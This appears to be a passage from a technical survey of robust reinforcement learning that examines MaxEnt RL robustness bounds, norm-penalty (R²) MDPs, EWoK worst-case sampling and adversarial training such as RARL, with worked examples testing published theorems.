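The average is over the transitions the policy makes under $P_0$, and $P$ is the adversary's best choice. The inequality drops the first term, which cannot be negative for discrete states. Eysenbach and Levine conclude that the set is at least as large as the policy's entropy, and that a larger entropy weight enlarges the set.

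### How the proof turns changed dynamics into changed rewards

The expected return under $P$ equals an expected return under $P_0$ in which each run carries a weight, the product of the ratios $P/P_0$ along it. The proof takes the logarithm of this expression and twice uses Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The result is

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\sum_t r\Big] \ge \log T + \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\Big[\sum_t \Big(\frac{1}{T}\log r - \Delta_t\Big)\Big], \qquad \Delta_t = \log \frac{P_0}{P}.$$

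In $\Delta_t$, $P_0$ and $P$ stand for the probabilities that the two models give to the transition at step $t$. The right-hand side averages only over the nominal dynamics. The adversary's changes appear as a cut $\Delta_t$ to the reward of each transition, so the duality behind the reward theorem applies. In that theorem the cut depended on the action, and the duality produced the policy's entropy. Here the cut depends on the action and the next state together, so the duality produces their joint entropy, which is the policy's entropy plus the entropy of the next state. The entropy of the next state gives the second term of $\bar r$.

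Within the budget, the expected total cut is at most $\epsilon$ minus this joint entropy. The argument therefore yields

$$\min_{P} \mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\sum_t r\Big] \ge T \exp\big(J(\pi; P_0, \bar r) - \epsilon\big).$$

The printed theorem lacks the $-\epsilon$, which is also missing from Theorem 4.1, but the omission is more serious here. With ten steps, a reward of 1 at each, a policy with entropy 0.5 in every state, and next states with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 (entropy 0.325), the left side of the printed inequality is $10 + 5 = 15$ under any dynamics. The right side is $10\,e^{8.25}$, about 38,000, so the inequality can hold only if the set is empty. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, derive a similar bound for a different entropy bonus that includes the budget in the bound.

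### A one-dimensional example

Eysenbach and Levine work out the set for a system whose states and actions both lie between −10 and 10. The next state is $As + Ba$ plus Gaussian noise with variance 1, and the reward is $s^2$. The adversary doubles the variance and shifts the mean by $\beta$. The integral then has a closed form, and the divergence per step is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2 + \log\big(2\sqrt{2\pi}\big) + \log 20 \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2 + 4.61.$$

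(The paper has $8\sqrt{\pi}$ where it should have $2\sqrt{2\pi}$, an arithmetic error that raises the constant to 5.65.) The $\log 20$ comes from the length of the action interval. A budget of 6.61 per step therefore covers any shift up to 2. The noise is the same in every state, so the policy can train on $\bar r = \frac{2}{T}\log|s|$.

If the adversary keeps the original variance instead of doubling it, the divergence is infinite, because the ratio of the two densities doesn't shrink in the tails. Restricting the integral to states between −10 and 10 makes the divergence finite but still large. For a nominal mean of zero, shifting the mean by 1 gives a divergence of about 13.5 per step with the original variance and 5.1 with the doubled variance. This is a problem for robotics, where a heavier load or a steady wind mostly shifts the next state without adding noise.

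### Are the training dynamics in the set?

The divergence is also nonzero when the dynamics don't change. With $P = P_0$ every ratio equals 1, so in the Gaussian example the divergence per step is the logarithm of the area of the action and state intervals, $\log 400 = 5.99$. Doubling the noise gives a smaller divergence than this.

Lemma 4.3 is about discrete actions, so the robot at the polished floor is a fairer test. This check is not in the paper. Crossing the floor has two possible outcomes and taking the carpet has one, so three transitions have positive probability, and the nominal dynamics therefore have a divergence of $\log 3 = 1.099$ from themselves. The table varies the floor's dynamics and leaves the carpet's unchanged.

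| Floor | Probability of crossing | Probability of falling | Divergence from nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less slippery | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.934 |
| Nominal | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.099 |
| Slicker | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.956 |
| Slicker still | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.963 |
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.099 |

By the lemma, the budget is at least the policy's entropy, which with two actions is at most $\log 2 = 0.693$. No dynamics fit within that amount, not even the nominal ones, because the divergence is always at least 0.956. In discrete problems generally, the divergence per step is at least the logarithm of the number of actions, and no policy's entropy exceeds that logarithm. The lower bound on the budget therefore doesn't establish that the set contains any dynamics. The problem originates in the proof of the theorem, which treats the nominal dynamics as allowed under every positive budget.

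A designer can fix this by choosing a budget large enough to include the nominal dynamics, but the guarantee is then very weak. Suppose the ten-step example, with a reward of 1 at each step, has two actions, each with two possible next states. Including the nominal dynamics then requires a budget of $10 \log 4 = 13.86$. The corrected bound is $10\,e^{8.25-13.86}$, about 0.04, although the return is 10 whatever the adversary does. With a hundred steps, the guaranteed return is below $10^{-20}$, although the actual return is 100.

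Jensen's inequality also loosens the bound. Suppose the reward is 1 at nine steps and 0.01 at the tenth. The return is 9.01, but averaging the logarithms reduces it to 6.31, even if the adversary changes nothing.

### The distance between the theorem and ordinary training

Hardly anyone trains on $\bar r$. Multiplying the theorem's objective by $T$ doesn't change which policy is best, and gives the logarithm of the reward plus entropy with a weight of $T$, which is 100 for an episode of 100 steps. In the obstacle test, Eysenbach and Levine used the ordinary reward with an entropy weight of 0.01. That reward is also built from negative distances and control costs, which have no logarithm.

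They also suggest that ordinary MaxEnt RL implicitly solves a robust problem for some other reward, which can be found by inverting the formula. If the noise is constant and the policy trains on a reward $R$, the other reward is $e^{TR}$, up to a constant factor. With $T = 100$ steps, a difference of 0.1 in $R$ becomes a factor of about 22,000 in the other reward. A policy that is robust for such a reward need not be robust for $R$.

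The theorem also assumes that the next state has finite entropy. The standard simulated robot tasks violate this because the current state and action fully determine the next state, and a deterministic outcome in a continuous space has an entropy of minus infinity. Adding a little noise to the simulator would satisfy the assumption, but the set of dynamics the theorem covers would still not include the obstacle. The obstacle makes some previously possible transitions impossible, which puts a zero in the denominator of the divergence. If the policy ever comes close enough for one of its available actions to hit the obstacle, no finite budget covers the change.

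The set also does not match the ones designers normally use. A KL set is centred on the nominal model. $H_\infty$ control, a branch of control theory, limits how much a system can amplify a disturbance. Eysenbach and Levine leave open how MaxEnt RL relates to both, and allow that it may not be robust in either sense.

### The experiments with changed physics

The experimental case for MaxEnt RL's robustness is stronger than the theoretical one. In the broadest comparison, Eysenbach and Levine compared MaxEnt RL with two methods that Chen Tessler and coauthors published in 2019, both of which train a policy against an opponent that interferes with its actions. They reused the benchmark from the 2019 work, in which the test robots have different masses from the training robots, and averaged 30 episodes for each of five training runs. MaxEnt RL with a large entropy weight did at least as well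 overall as the two methods designed for robustness.

Part of that result could come from a newer base algorithm, since the competing methods build on an older one. To check this, the experimenters gave the competing methods larger networks, a second critic or more exploration noise. None of these changes helped much, except that one method with larger networks became the best on Hopper, a one-legged robot, when the mass was large.

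Other tests changed the task in different ways:

| Change at test time | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle between puck and goal | Entropy weight 0.01 against 0.00001, same code | MaxEnt policy often gets around it |
| Button moved nearer or farther | Entropy weight 10 against practically zero | MaxEnt policy more robust |
| Puck displaced in a random direction at step 20 | Several entropy weights | Only the largest weight withstands large displacements |
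| Hole for a peg moved to the worst position found | MaxEnt RL against standard RL | Only MaxEnt RL succeeds at 1.5 and 2 cm |

The peg test is the closest to a worst-case test. For each trained policy, an evolutionary search looked for the hole position where it performed worst. Both policies succeeded nearly every time when the hole could move only slightly, and both failed when it could move more than 2 cm. The search adapts to the policy, as the theorem's adversary does, but it searches over hole positions rather than the theorem's set.

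Robustness appeared only when the entropy weight was relatively large, and what counts as large varies by task. The weights that worked in the obstacle and button tests differ by a factor of a thousand, presumably because the tasks have different reward scales. A default weight tuned for fast learning may give no protection.

Adding noise to an ordinary policy did not have the same effect as MaxEnt training in a navigation task with penalized regions near the start and a new L-shaped wall farther on. Independent Gaussian noise helped the ordinary policy get around the wall, but it also pushed the agent into the penalized regions. The MaxEnt policy acted almost deterministically near those regions and more randomly later, where there was room.

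### Many routes or a wider margin

Eysenbach and Levine attribute the robustness to variety in the policy's actions. Suppose three routes to a goal are equally good and an adversary who knows the policy can block one of them. A policy that always takes the same route never reaches the goal, while one that picks a route at random reaches it two times in three.

But an entropy bonus rewards random *actions*, so an agent can collect it by wobbling along a single path rather than taking different routes. Ashlag and colleagues compared this usual bonus with one for *state entropy*, which rewards a policy for spreading its visits over many states. They repeated the puck test with a wall on the best path, using 25 training runs per method. The agent with the state bonus was substantially more successful than the one with only the action bonus, which they describe as prone to catastrophic failure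 when a large obstacle blocks its one good path.

This result is less favourable to MaxEnt RL than that of the original test. The two studies used different training algorithms and obstacles, and Ashlag and colleagues capped the weight of each bonus at the largest value that reduced nominal performance by less than 5 percent. That cap may rule out the large weights that the earlier results depended on.

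Results in a small grid maze were similar. The state bonus was clearly better against a large wall. When small obstacles were scattered everywhere, the action bonus was slightly ahead, and both beat training without a bonus. Estimating state entropy takes many runs, and with only a few runs per estimate, the state bonus could do worse than the action bonus. The agents with the state bonus also received some action bonus to keep training stable, so the tests don't completely isolate the effect of state entropy.

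Another mechanism doesn't need the agent to vary its actions at test time. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, study tasks with states that the agent must never enter, such as the bottom of a cliff. With $k$ safe actions available, a safe policy can have an entropy of at most $\log k$. This limit is 1.386 per step in the open, where four moves are safe, and 1.099 beside the cliff, where one of the four is fatal. Over ten steps along the edge, the agent gives up as much as 2.9 units of entropy, so with an entropy weight of 1, a detour that loses less reward than that can be worth taking. A larger weight pushes the path farther from the edge.

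Massiani and colleagues then remove the policy's randomness by always taking its most probable action (its *mode*). They find that the resulting policy keeps a safety margin and withstands more action noise than training contained. They also prove that a large enough penalty for failure can replace the hard constraint, so a standard algorithm such as soft actor-critic can solve the problem. They show the link between entropy and robustness only empirically, and it concerns avoiding forbidden states under noisy actions, whereas Theorem 4.2 concerns the return.

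### When a larger weight backfires

If robustness needs a large entropy weight, the harm it can do matters as much as the benefit. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example in which the bonus leads the agent to choose the wrong action. The agent's first action leads to either a good state or a bad one. In the good state, actions range from −1 to 1. Those between −0.1 and 0.1 earn a reward of 1, and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1.

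An agent that can act precisely should choose the good state. With an entropy weight of $\alpha$, and ignoring the slight discount, the good state is worth about $1 + \alpha\log 0.2$ to a MaxEnt agent, because only an interval of length 0.2 is usable. The bad state is worth $-1 + \alpha\log 2$, because the agent can act as randomly as it likes there. At a weight of 1, these values are −0.61 and −0.31, so the agent prefers the bad state, as it does at any weight above about 0.87. In the experiment, soft actor-critic learned to choose the bad state, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) learned to choose the good one.

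More training would not help, since the wrong choice is optimal for the MaxEnt objective. Zhang and colleagues also prove that such traps can be added to any MDP without changing which policy is optimal for reward alone. They found the same failure in a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a path. Soft actor-critic learned the task under simplified dynamics but always failed under realistic ones, where PPO could succeed. Few actions are usable when the quadrotor flies near the edge of instability, while the states after a mistake allow high entropy but no recovery. In the cliff example, by contrast, the penalty for falling outweighs any entropy available afterwards.

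The evidence on observation noise is similarly mixed. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO at five entropy levels on chaotic systems. More entropy made the policies less sensitive to noise, but on one system the trend reversed past a threshold. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DR-SAC*, added an explicit worst-case update to soft actor-critic. This raised its average reward under disturbances by a factor of up to 9.8, so the entropy bonus alone had provided much less protection than was possible.

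### Why no entropy term can match the worst case exactly

A better theorem could tighten the bound but not turn it into an equality. Ashlag and colleagues prove this for every penalty that depends only on the policy and the nominal dynamics, which includes action entropy, state entropy and any mixture of them. Suppose such a penalty equaled the loss from worst-case dynamics, for some uncertainty set that also depends only on the policy and the nominal dynamics. When the reward is the same in every state, changing the dynamics has no effect on the return, so the loss and the penalty would both be zero. Since the penalty doesn't depend on the reward, it would then be zero for every other reward as well.

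## Norm penalties that reproduce worst-case dynamics exactly

The proof by Ashlag and colleagues rules out penalties that ignore the rewards. It does not apply to penalties that depend on the value function, because values depend on rewards. Derman and colleagues construct such a penalty for uncertainty sets shaped like balls around the nominal model. The penalty equals the worst-case loss exactly and adds little computation to an ordinary update. But the ball also contains changes that no real environment could undergo, which limit how much uncertainty the method can handle.

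### From the robust problem to a penalty

The derivation starts from a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the worst-case value function is the largest function $v$ that satisfies

$$v(s) \le \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')\Big]$$

in every state and for every member $(P,r)$ of the uncertainty set. The worst-case values themselves satisfy these inequalities. No other solution can exceed them, because applying the inequality over and over under the worst dynamics drives the right-hand side down to the worst-case value.

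Now write each member as the nominal model plus a change, $P = P_0 + p$ and $r = r_0 + x$. The nominal part is the same for every member, so only the most harmful change matters. If the set is $s$-rectangular, the adversary can choose that change separately in each state. The reward change costs $\sigma_{\mathcal{R}_s}(-\pi_s)$, the same support function as before. The dynamics change costs

$$\max_{p} \; -\gamma \sum_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid a)\, \pi(a \mid s)\, v(s').$$

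This is Theorem 2 of Derman and colleagues. The second penalty measures how far the set extends in a direction that depends on both the policy and the values, through the products $\pi(a \mid s)\,v(s')$.

For a ball, the maximum has a simple formula. Suppose the changes in a state form a table with one entry per action and next state, and the square root of the sum of the squared entries is at most $\alpha^P$. The most harmful change points directly against the table of products, so it costs $\gamma\alpha^P$ times that table's length. The sum of the squared products factors into $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)^2$ times $\sum_{s'} v(s')^2$, so the length is $\|\pi_s\|\,\|v\|$. With a reward ball of radius $\alpha^r$, the total penalty in Corollary 2 is

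$$\|\pi_s\|\,\big(\alpha^r + \gamma\, \alpha^P \|v\|\big).$$

The policy's norm is 1 if it always takes the same action and $1/\sqrt{n}$ if it chooses uniformly among $n$ actions. Randomizing lowers the penalty because the adversary has a single budget for all the actions in a state. If each action has its own uncertainty ball, as under $(s,a)$-rectangularity, randomizing loses this advantage and the penalty for each action is $\alpha^r + \gamma\alpha^P\|v\|$.

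### The update and what it costs

Derman and colleagues call the resulting problem a *twice regularized*, or R², MDP, because the penalty involves both the policy and the value function. Its Bellman update is

$$v(s) \leftarrow \max_{\pi_s} \Big\{ \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r_0(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_0(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big] - \|\pi_s\|\big(\alpha^r + \gamma\alpha^P\|v\|\big) \Big\}.$$

The inner minimum over dynamics is gone. A planner computes $\|v\|$ once per sweep and then works with the nominal model alone.

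The same idea works without a known model. Q-learning keeps a table of values $q(s,a)$ and, after each observed transition, moves one entry toward $r + \gamma \max_b q(s',b)$. The R² version subtracts $\alpha^r + \gamma\alpha^P\|v\|$ from that target, with $v(s) = \max_b q(s,b)$. Derman and colleagues prove that this version converges to the robust optimum for $(s,a)$-rectangular balls if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

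They compared the computing time with ordinary methods and with robust methods that call an optimization solver:

| Computation | Ordinary | R² | Robust, with solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating one policy in a 5×5 maze | 0.008 s | 0.02 s | 54.8 s |
| Finding the best policy in the maze | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 98 to 119 s |
| One q-learning update on a 10×10 grid | 1.2 µs | 7.7 µs | 30 ms |
| One neural-network update on Cartpole | 0.25 ms | 0.83 ms | 7.7 ms |

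The solver was a general-purpose one, so the specialized algorithms of Ho and colleagues would narrow the gap.

In the maze, the agent starts at a random position and receives 1 at one exit or 10 at another. For a policy that moves at random, the R² and robust evaluations gave the same values, which Derman and colleagues take as numerical confirmation of Theorem 2. But the dynamics radius was only 0.00001. With 25 states and values of at most 10, the dynamics penalty was below 0.0005 per step and could lower a value by less than 0.005 in total, and the program's stopping tolerance was 0.001. The two evaluations differed more at larger radii. Derman and colleagues attribute this partly to accumulated solver errors and partly to a constraint that their formula ignores.

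### Changes that are not probabilities

The ignored constraint is that probabilities must be non-negative and sum to one. For the robot at the polished floor, moving 0.2 of probability from success (worth 10) to falling (worth 0) is a change of length $0.2\sqrt{2} = 0.283$. But the most harmful change within a ball of that radius lowers the probability of success from 0.9 to 0.617 and leaves the probability of falling at 0.1, so the two sum to 0.717. Crossing is then worth 5.55 instead of the correct worst case of 6.3.

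This makes the result depend on where the designer sets the zero of the reward scale. In the earlier case, the adversary can move only 0.05 of the crossing's probability, so crossing (7.65) still beats the carpet (7.2). Adding 10 to every reward raises the value of every later state by 100 and cannot change which route is better. But the norm of the values, counting only the two outcomes of crossing, rises from 10 to 149 and the penalty from 0.64 to 9.46, so the robot takes the carpet.

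Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*, call the original assumption unrealistic and require the changes to sum to zero. The norm of the value function then becomes its *spread*,

$$\kappa(v) = \min_{w} \|v - w\|,$$

where the same number $w$ is subtracted from every value. The spread does not change when all values rise together. In the crossing example it is 7.07, which gives a penalty of 0.45 and the correct value of 7.65 with or without the extra reward. The spread is also zero when every state has the same value, as the argument of Ashlag and colleagues requires, whereas the plain norm is not.

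For $s$-rectangular sets, Kumar and colleagues also derive the best policy. It never takes an action whose value is below a threshold. For Euclidean balls, it chooses each remaining action with probability proportional to how far its value exceeds the threshold. On the earlier bandit with rewards of 2 and 1, a penalty weight of 1 gives a policy that always picks the first arm, while a weight of 2 gives probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31.

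Negative probabilities remain possible unless the radius is small. Suppose a ball limits the sum of the absolute changes to 0.4, enough to move 0.2 of probability. The spread is then half the gap between the best and worst values, or 5 here, so the penalty is 1.8 for both routes. This penalty is exact for crossing, but the carpet never leads to the faster workstation, and the worst-case dynamics it assumes give that outcome a probability of −0.2. The carpet's value therefore falls to 5.4 instead of the correct 5.76. Kumar and colleagues show how to exclude states that no action can reach from the current one, but this doesn't help here because crossing can reach the faster workstation.

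### How small the radius must be

The invalid changes also explain the limit on the radius in the convergence proof. Suppose two guesses at the value function differ by at most $d$ in every state. The nominal part of the update reduces the difference to $\gamma d$. But the norms of the two guesses can differ by $\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|}\,d$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, so the penalty can add back $\gamma\alpha^P\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|}\,d$. The error is certain to shrink only if

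$$\alpha^P < \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|}}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and 100 states, the limit is about 0.001, so the adversary can move at most 0.0007 of probability from one outcome to another. A designer would need almost 700,000 trials to estimate a fall probability near 0.1 that precisely at 95 percent confidence, and with that much data would have little need for a robust policy. Even in the robot example, with a discount factor of 0.9 and four states, the adversary can shift at most 0.039, well below the 0.1 at which the robot should change route.

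The limit on the radius comes from the shape of the ball. Real uncertainty about dynamics does not require it, since robust value iteration over valid distributions converges at any radius. The ball includes a change that adds a little probability to every next state, for a total of $\alpha^P\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|}$. At the limit, this extra probability cancels the discounting, and with negative rewards the worst-case return has no finite value. Measuring changes by the sum of their absolute values makes the limit $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which no longer depends on the number of states. At a discount factor of 0.99, that still allows only 0.005 of the probability to move between next states.

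Derman and colleagues need a second condition to prove that their planner finds an optimal policy. They leave its interpretation open, but it reduces to requiring that the radius not exceed the smallest nominal probability of any next state. In a maze, one step reaches only neighbouring squares, so that probability is zero and no positive radius meets the condition. The same is true of almost any physical task. The update can still converge in these cases, because convergence needs only the first condition, but the optimality theorem does not cover them.

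### Equal radii leave the policy almost unchanged

A designer who doesn't know where the model is wrong may give every state and action a separate ball of the same size, as Derman and colleagues did in the maze. The penalty is then a single number $c$ for the whole task. In a task that never ends, subtracting $c$ at every step lowers every optimal value by $c/(1-\gamma)$ without changing the ranking of actions. The robust policy is therefore the ordinary optimal policy, with a lower estimate of its return. Replacing the norm with the spread doesn't change this. In a task that can end, subtracting $c$ at every step favours policies that finish sooner.

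The penalty can protect against bad dynamics only if the radii differ, with larger ones where the model is less reliable. In the robot example, this means placing uncertainty on the polished floor and not the carpet. When all the actions in a state share a budget, even equal radii have an effect, because the policy's norm then favours random choices, much as an entropy bonus does.

This affects how to interpret the learning experiments, all of which used equal radii. In the 10×10 grid, a rover looks for a short path to a goal, and shorter paths carry a greater risk of hitting a rock. Derman and colleagues trained the rover with reliable steering and then tested it with random moves. The R² policy did about as well as the robust one, and both were less sensitive to this change than the ordinary policy. The theorem does not explain the improvement, because a charge per step would, if anything,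 make the shorter, riskier path more attractive.

### The deep version

For larger problems, Derman and colleagues add the penalty to double DQN, a method that trains a neural network to estimate action values. The program can't list every state, so it estimates $\|v\|$ from a random batch of stored observations and smooths the estimate over time. Because the estimate is a sum over the batch, doubling the batch size raises both the norm and the penalty by about 41 percent, so a radius tuned with one batch size gives a different penalty with another. The convergence condition doesn't help in choosing the radius either, since its limit falls to zero as the number of states grows.

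They trained ordinary, robust and R² versions on three standard control tasks with five random seeds each, then changed the physics:

- In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the R² and robust agents generally withstood the changes better than the ordinary agent. Changing the pole's mass made no difference between the three.
- In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link arm, both were again more robust than the ordinary agent.
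- In Mountaincar, where the agent drives a weak car up a hill, the R² agent withstood changes in gravity much better than both of the others.

In another test, the physics changed abruptly at step 20, and the R² and robust agents again did better than the ordinary agent as the change grew.

In all three tasks, the reward is the same at every step until the episode ends, so the optimal policy makes the episode as long or as short as possible. A small constant penalty per step doesn't change that policy, so the gains must come from how the penalty affects training or from differences between runs. The Mountaincar result fits this explanation, because the R² agent beat the robust agent whose objective it was meant to reproduce, and it had already done better than both other agents during training. The experiments show that the penalty takes little compute and can help in practice, but they don't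 test the equivalence theorem.

### Policy gradients from the worst dynamics

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its return. Derman and colleagues could not extend them to uncertain dynamics, because the gradient of the penalty depends on the gradient of the value function and the reverse. Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, get around this by finding the worst dynamics explicitly. For balls whose changes sum to zero, with a separate ball of radius $\beta_{s,a}$ for each state and action, they are

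$$P(s' \mid s,a) = P_0(s' \mid s,a) - \beta_{s,a}\, u(s').$$

For a Euclidean ball, $u(s')$ is the value of $s'$ minus the average value, divided by the spread. The adversary moves probability from states with above-average values to the others. Since $u$ is the same for every state and action, the change to the transition matrix has rank one. Two calculations under the nominal dynamics are therefore enough to find how often the policy would visit each state under the worst-case dynamics.

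On randomly generated problems with up to 500 states and 50 actions, the robust gradient took 1.3 to 1.5 times as long to compute as the ordinary one for balls that limit the sum of absolute changes. With a linear-program solver, it took 77 to 5,343 times as long. These experiments measured only speed. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the balls may include "absurd models" and make policies too cautious, and they leave open how to estimate the visit correction without bias from samples alone.

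The formula also depends on rectangularity, so it doesn't cover a single unknown friction coefficient for an entire floor. According to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), nothing was known about the form of the worst dynamics without rectangularity.

### Sampling from the worst dynamics

Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2023), in *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*, avoid both the penalty and the invalid probabilities. Their method, EWoK, changes the simulator and leaves the learning algorithm alone. For a KL set, the worst dynamics have the form

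$$P(s' \mid s,a) = P_0(s' \mid s,a)\, \exp\!\Big(-\frac{v(s') - \omega}{\kappa}\Big),$$

where $\omega$ makes the probabilities sum to one and $\kappa$, here a temperature and not the spread, becomes smaller as the set grows. These are always valid probabilities, and they depend on the outcomes that each action can actually have.

At each step, EWoK draws several next states from the nominal simulator and keeps one, with probability proportional to $\exp(-v(s')/\kappa)$. Any standard algorithm can then train on the resulting transitions. In the robot example, $\kappa = 7.4$ raises the fall probability from the nominal 0.1 to 0.3, but only with many draws. With ten draws the robot falls 26 percent of the time, and with two draws 15 percent.

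Wang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, alternating between estimating the worst dynamics and re-evaluating the policy shrinks the error by a factor of $\gamma$ per round. The proof assumes exact values and a separate $\kappa$ for each state and action. The practical version uses a neural network and a single $\kappa$, so the designer doesn't directly control how the size of the uncertainty set varies across states.

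The experiments used Cartpole and a simulated walker that had to stand, walk or run, with two standard learning algorithms for each. EWoK generally lost less performance than the unmodified algorithms when the noise or the physics changed. On Cartpole it also beat domain randomization, even though that method trains on randomly varied physics, including the kind of change used in the test. The tested changes lie outside the KL set, so the improvement does not follow from the theorem. When the walker had to run, EWoK received less reward under the nominal physics.

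EWoK has two practical requirements. The designer must be able to draw several next states from the same situation, which is easy in a simulator but not on a real robot. The nominal dynamics must also be random, because in a deterministic simulator all the draws are identical and the method has no effect. Wang and colleagues added noise to the state in Cartpole and to the walker's actions. The form of that noise determines which disturbances the adversary can exploit, so a designer worried about friction needs noise that resembles its effect.

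*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated robots, describes such methods, which train only on the nominal model, as better founded mathematically than training on varied physics but weaker in performance, because they cannot learn from transitions under other dynamics. It leaves them out of its tests. The Cartpole result is evidence against that performance ranking, though Cartpole is much simpler than most of the benchmark's tasks.

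## Training against a learned adversary

EWoK calculates its worst dynamics from a formula. A popular alternative is to train the adversary as a second policy that learns by trial and error which disturbances do the most damage. The theoretical case for this method applies to the solution of the resulting game, but training may not reach that solution. Even on a system with a single state variable, the usual procedure can produce an unstable controller.

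### From H-infinity control to a second policy

The idea comes from $H_\infty$ control, which control theorists developed in the 1980s for linear systems with unknown disturbances. Let $w_t$ be the disturbance at step $t$, and let $z_t$ be the output the designer wants to keep small, which combines the system's state and the control effort. A controller achieves attenuation level $\gamma$ (here not the discount factor) if, starting from rest,

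$$\sum_t \|z_t\|^2 \le \gamma^2 \sum_t \|w_t\|^2$$

for every sequence of disturbances. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, review the equivalence between this problem and a two-player game. The controller minimizes $\sum_t (\|z_t\|^2 - \gamma^2\|w_t\|^2)$ and an adversary maximizes it, so $\gamma^2$ is the price the adversary pays for each unit of squared disturbance. A lower price demands a more robust controller, and below some minimum level no controller can meet the demand.

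Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya brought this game into reinforcement learning in *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2005). Their method learned from experience, without a model of the system. An actor chose the controls, a disturber chose the disturbances, and a critic estimated values. The method had no guarantee of convergence or stability, as Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) point out in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*.

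Pinto, Davidson and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which gave the method its usual name, RARL. They reason that simulator errors act like extra forces. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect is like a push against the robot's motion at the points of contact. A policy that withstands the worst pushes should therefore also withstand wrong values of friction or mass, without the designer having to list every parameter that might be wrong.

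The procedure alternates between the two players:

1. Give the policy and the adversary random starting parameters.
2. Freeze the adversary, run both in the simulator, and update the policy for a set number of rounds to raise its return.
3. Freeze the policy and update the adversary for a set number of rounds, with the negative of the policy's reward as its own.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The designer decides where the adversary can push and how hard. If the maximum force is zero, RARL is the same as ordinary training. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the policy from doing the task.

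### The original experiments

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five simulated tasks, using a trust-region method to update both the agent and the adversary. The adversary pushed the foot on Hopper, both feet on Walker2d, and the torso and both feet on HalfCheetah. The other tasks were Swimmer, a three-link robot in a viscous fluid, and InvertedPendulum, a pole on a cart. They trained 50 policies per task from different random seeds, with and without an adversary.

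On the four locomotion tasks, the average policy trained with RARL earned more than the average ordinary policy even when nothing disturbed it. The best policies from each method were closer:

| Task | Best ordinary policy | Best RARL policy |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2d | 5,418 | 5,854 |

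On Swimmer and Hopper, therefore, RARL's advantage came from fewer bad training runs and not from a better best policy.

The experimenters tested robustness by changing the mass of the pendulum or the robot's torso and, for the walking and hopping robots, also the friction. RARL policies kept more of their return than ordinary policies when either changed, and they earned considerably more for most combinations of mass and friction on Hopper and HalfCheetah. They also did better against a new adversary trained to defeat each finished policy, although this test is less independent because RARL had trained against adversaries of the same kind.

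Some of the learned pushes were unintuitive. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of motion, so the cart had to go faster to keep the pole from falling. A push the other way would have been easier to counter, because the cart could have slowed down.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

Write $R(\pi,\nu)$ for the return when policy $\pi$ faces adversary $\nu$. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair $(\pi^*,\nu^*)$ in which neither player can do better by changing alone:

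$$R(\pi,\nu^*) \;\le\; R(\pi^*,\nu^*) \;\le\; R(\pi^*,\nu) \qquad \text{for all } \pi \text{ and } \nu.$$

The right-hand inequality implies that $\pi^*$ earns at least the equilibrium return against every adversary. The left-hand one implies that no other policy earns more than that against $\nu^*$, so none has a better worst case. The equilibrium policy therefore solves the max-min problem exactly. Each fixed adversary determines the dynamics that the policy experiences, so the uncertainty set consists of all the dynamics that the adversary's permitted pushes can produce. The guarantee doesn't cover an error that no permitted push can reproduce, such as a delay in the robot's sensors.

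This argument assumes that both players have reached the equilibrium. Suppose a robot can take a left or a right passage and an adversary can block one of them. If the robot always goes left, the adversary learns to block the left. The robot then learns to go right, the adversary follows, and the cycle repeats. At the equilibrium, both choose at random with equal probability, but players who take turns finding their best response never reach it.

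Small gradient steps don't necessarily lead the players to an equilibrium. In a game where one player picks $x$ to minimize $xy$ and the other picks $y$ to maximize it, the equilibrium is at $x=y=0$. If both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, each step multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by about 1.005, so after 100 steps they are 64 percent farther away. If they take turns, they circle the equilibrium without converging to it.

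### Adversaries that interfere with actions

One version of the game does have a convergence proof. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) let the adversary interfere with the policy's actions in one of two ways. Eysenbach and Levine later compared both methods with MaxEnt RL.

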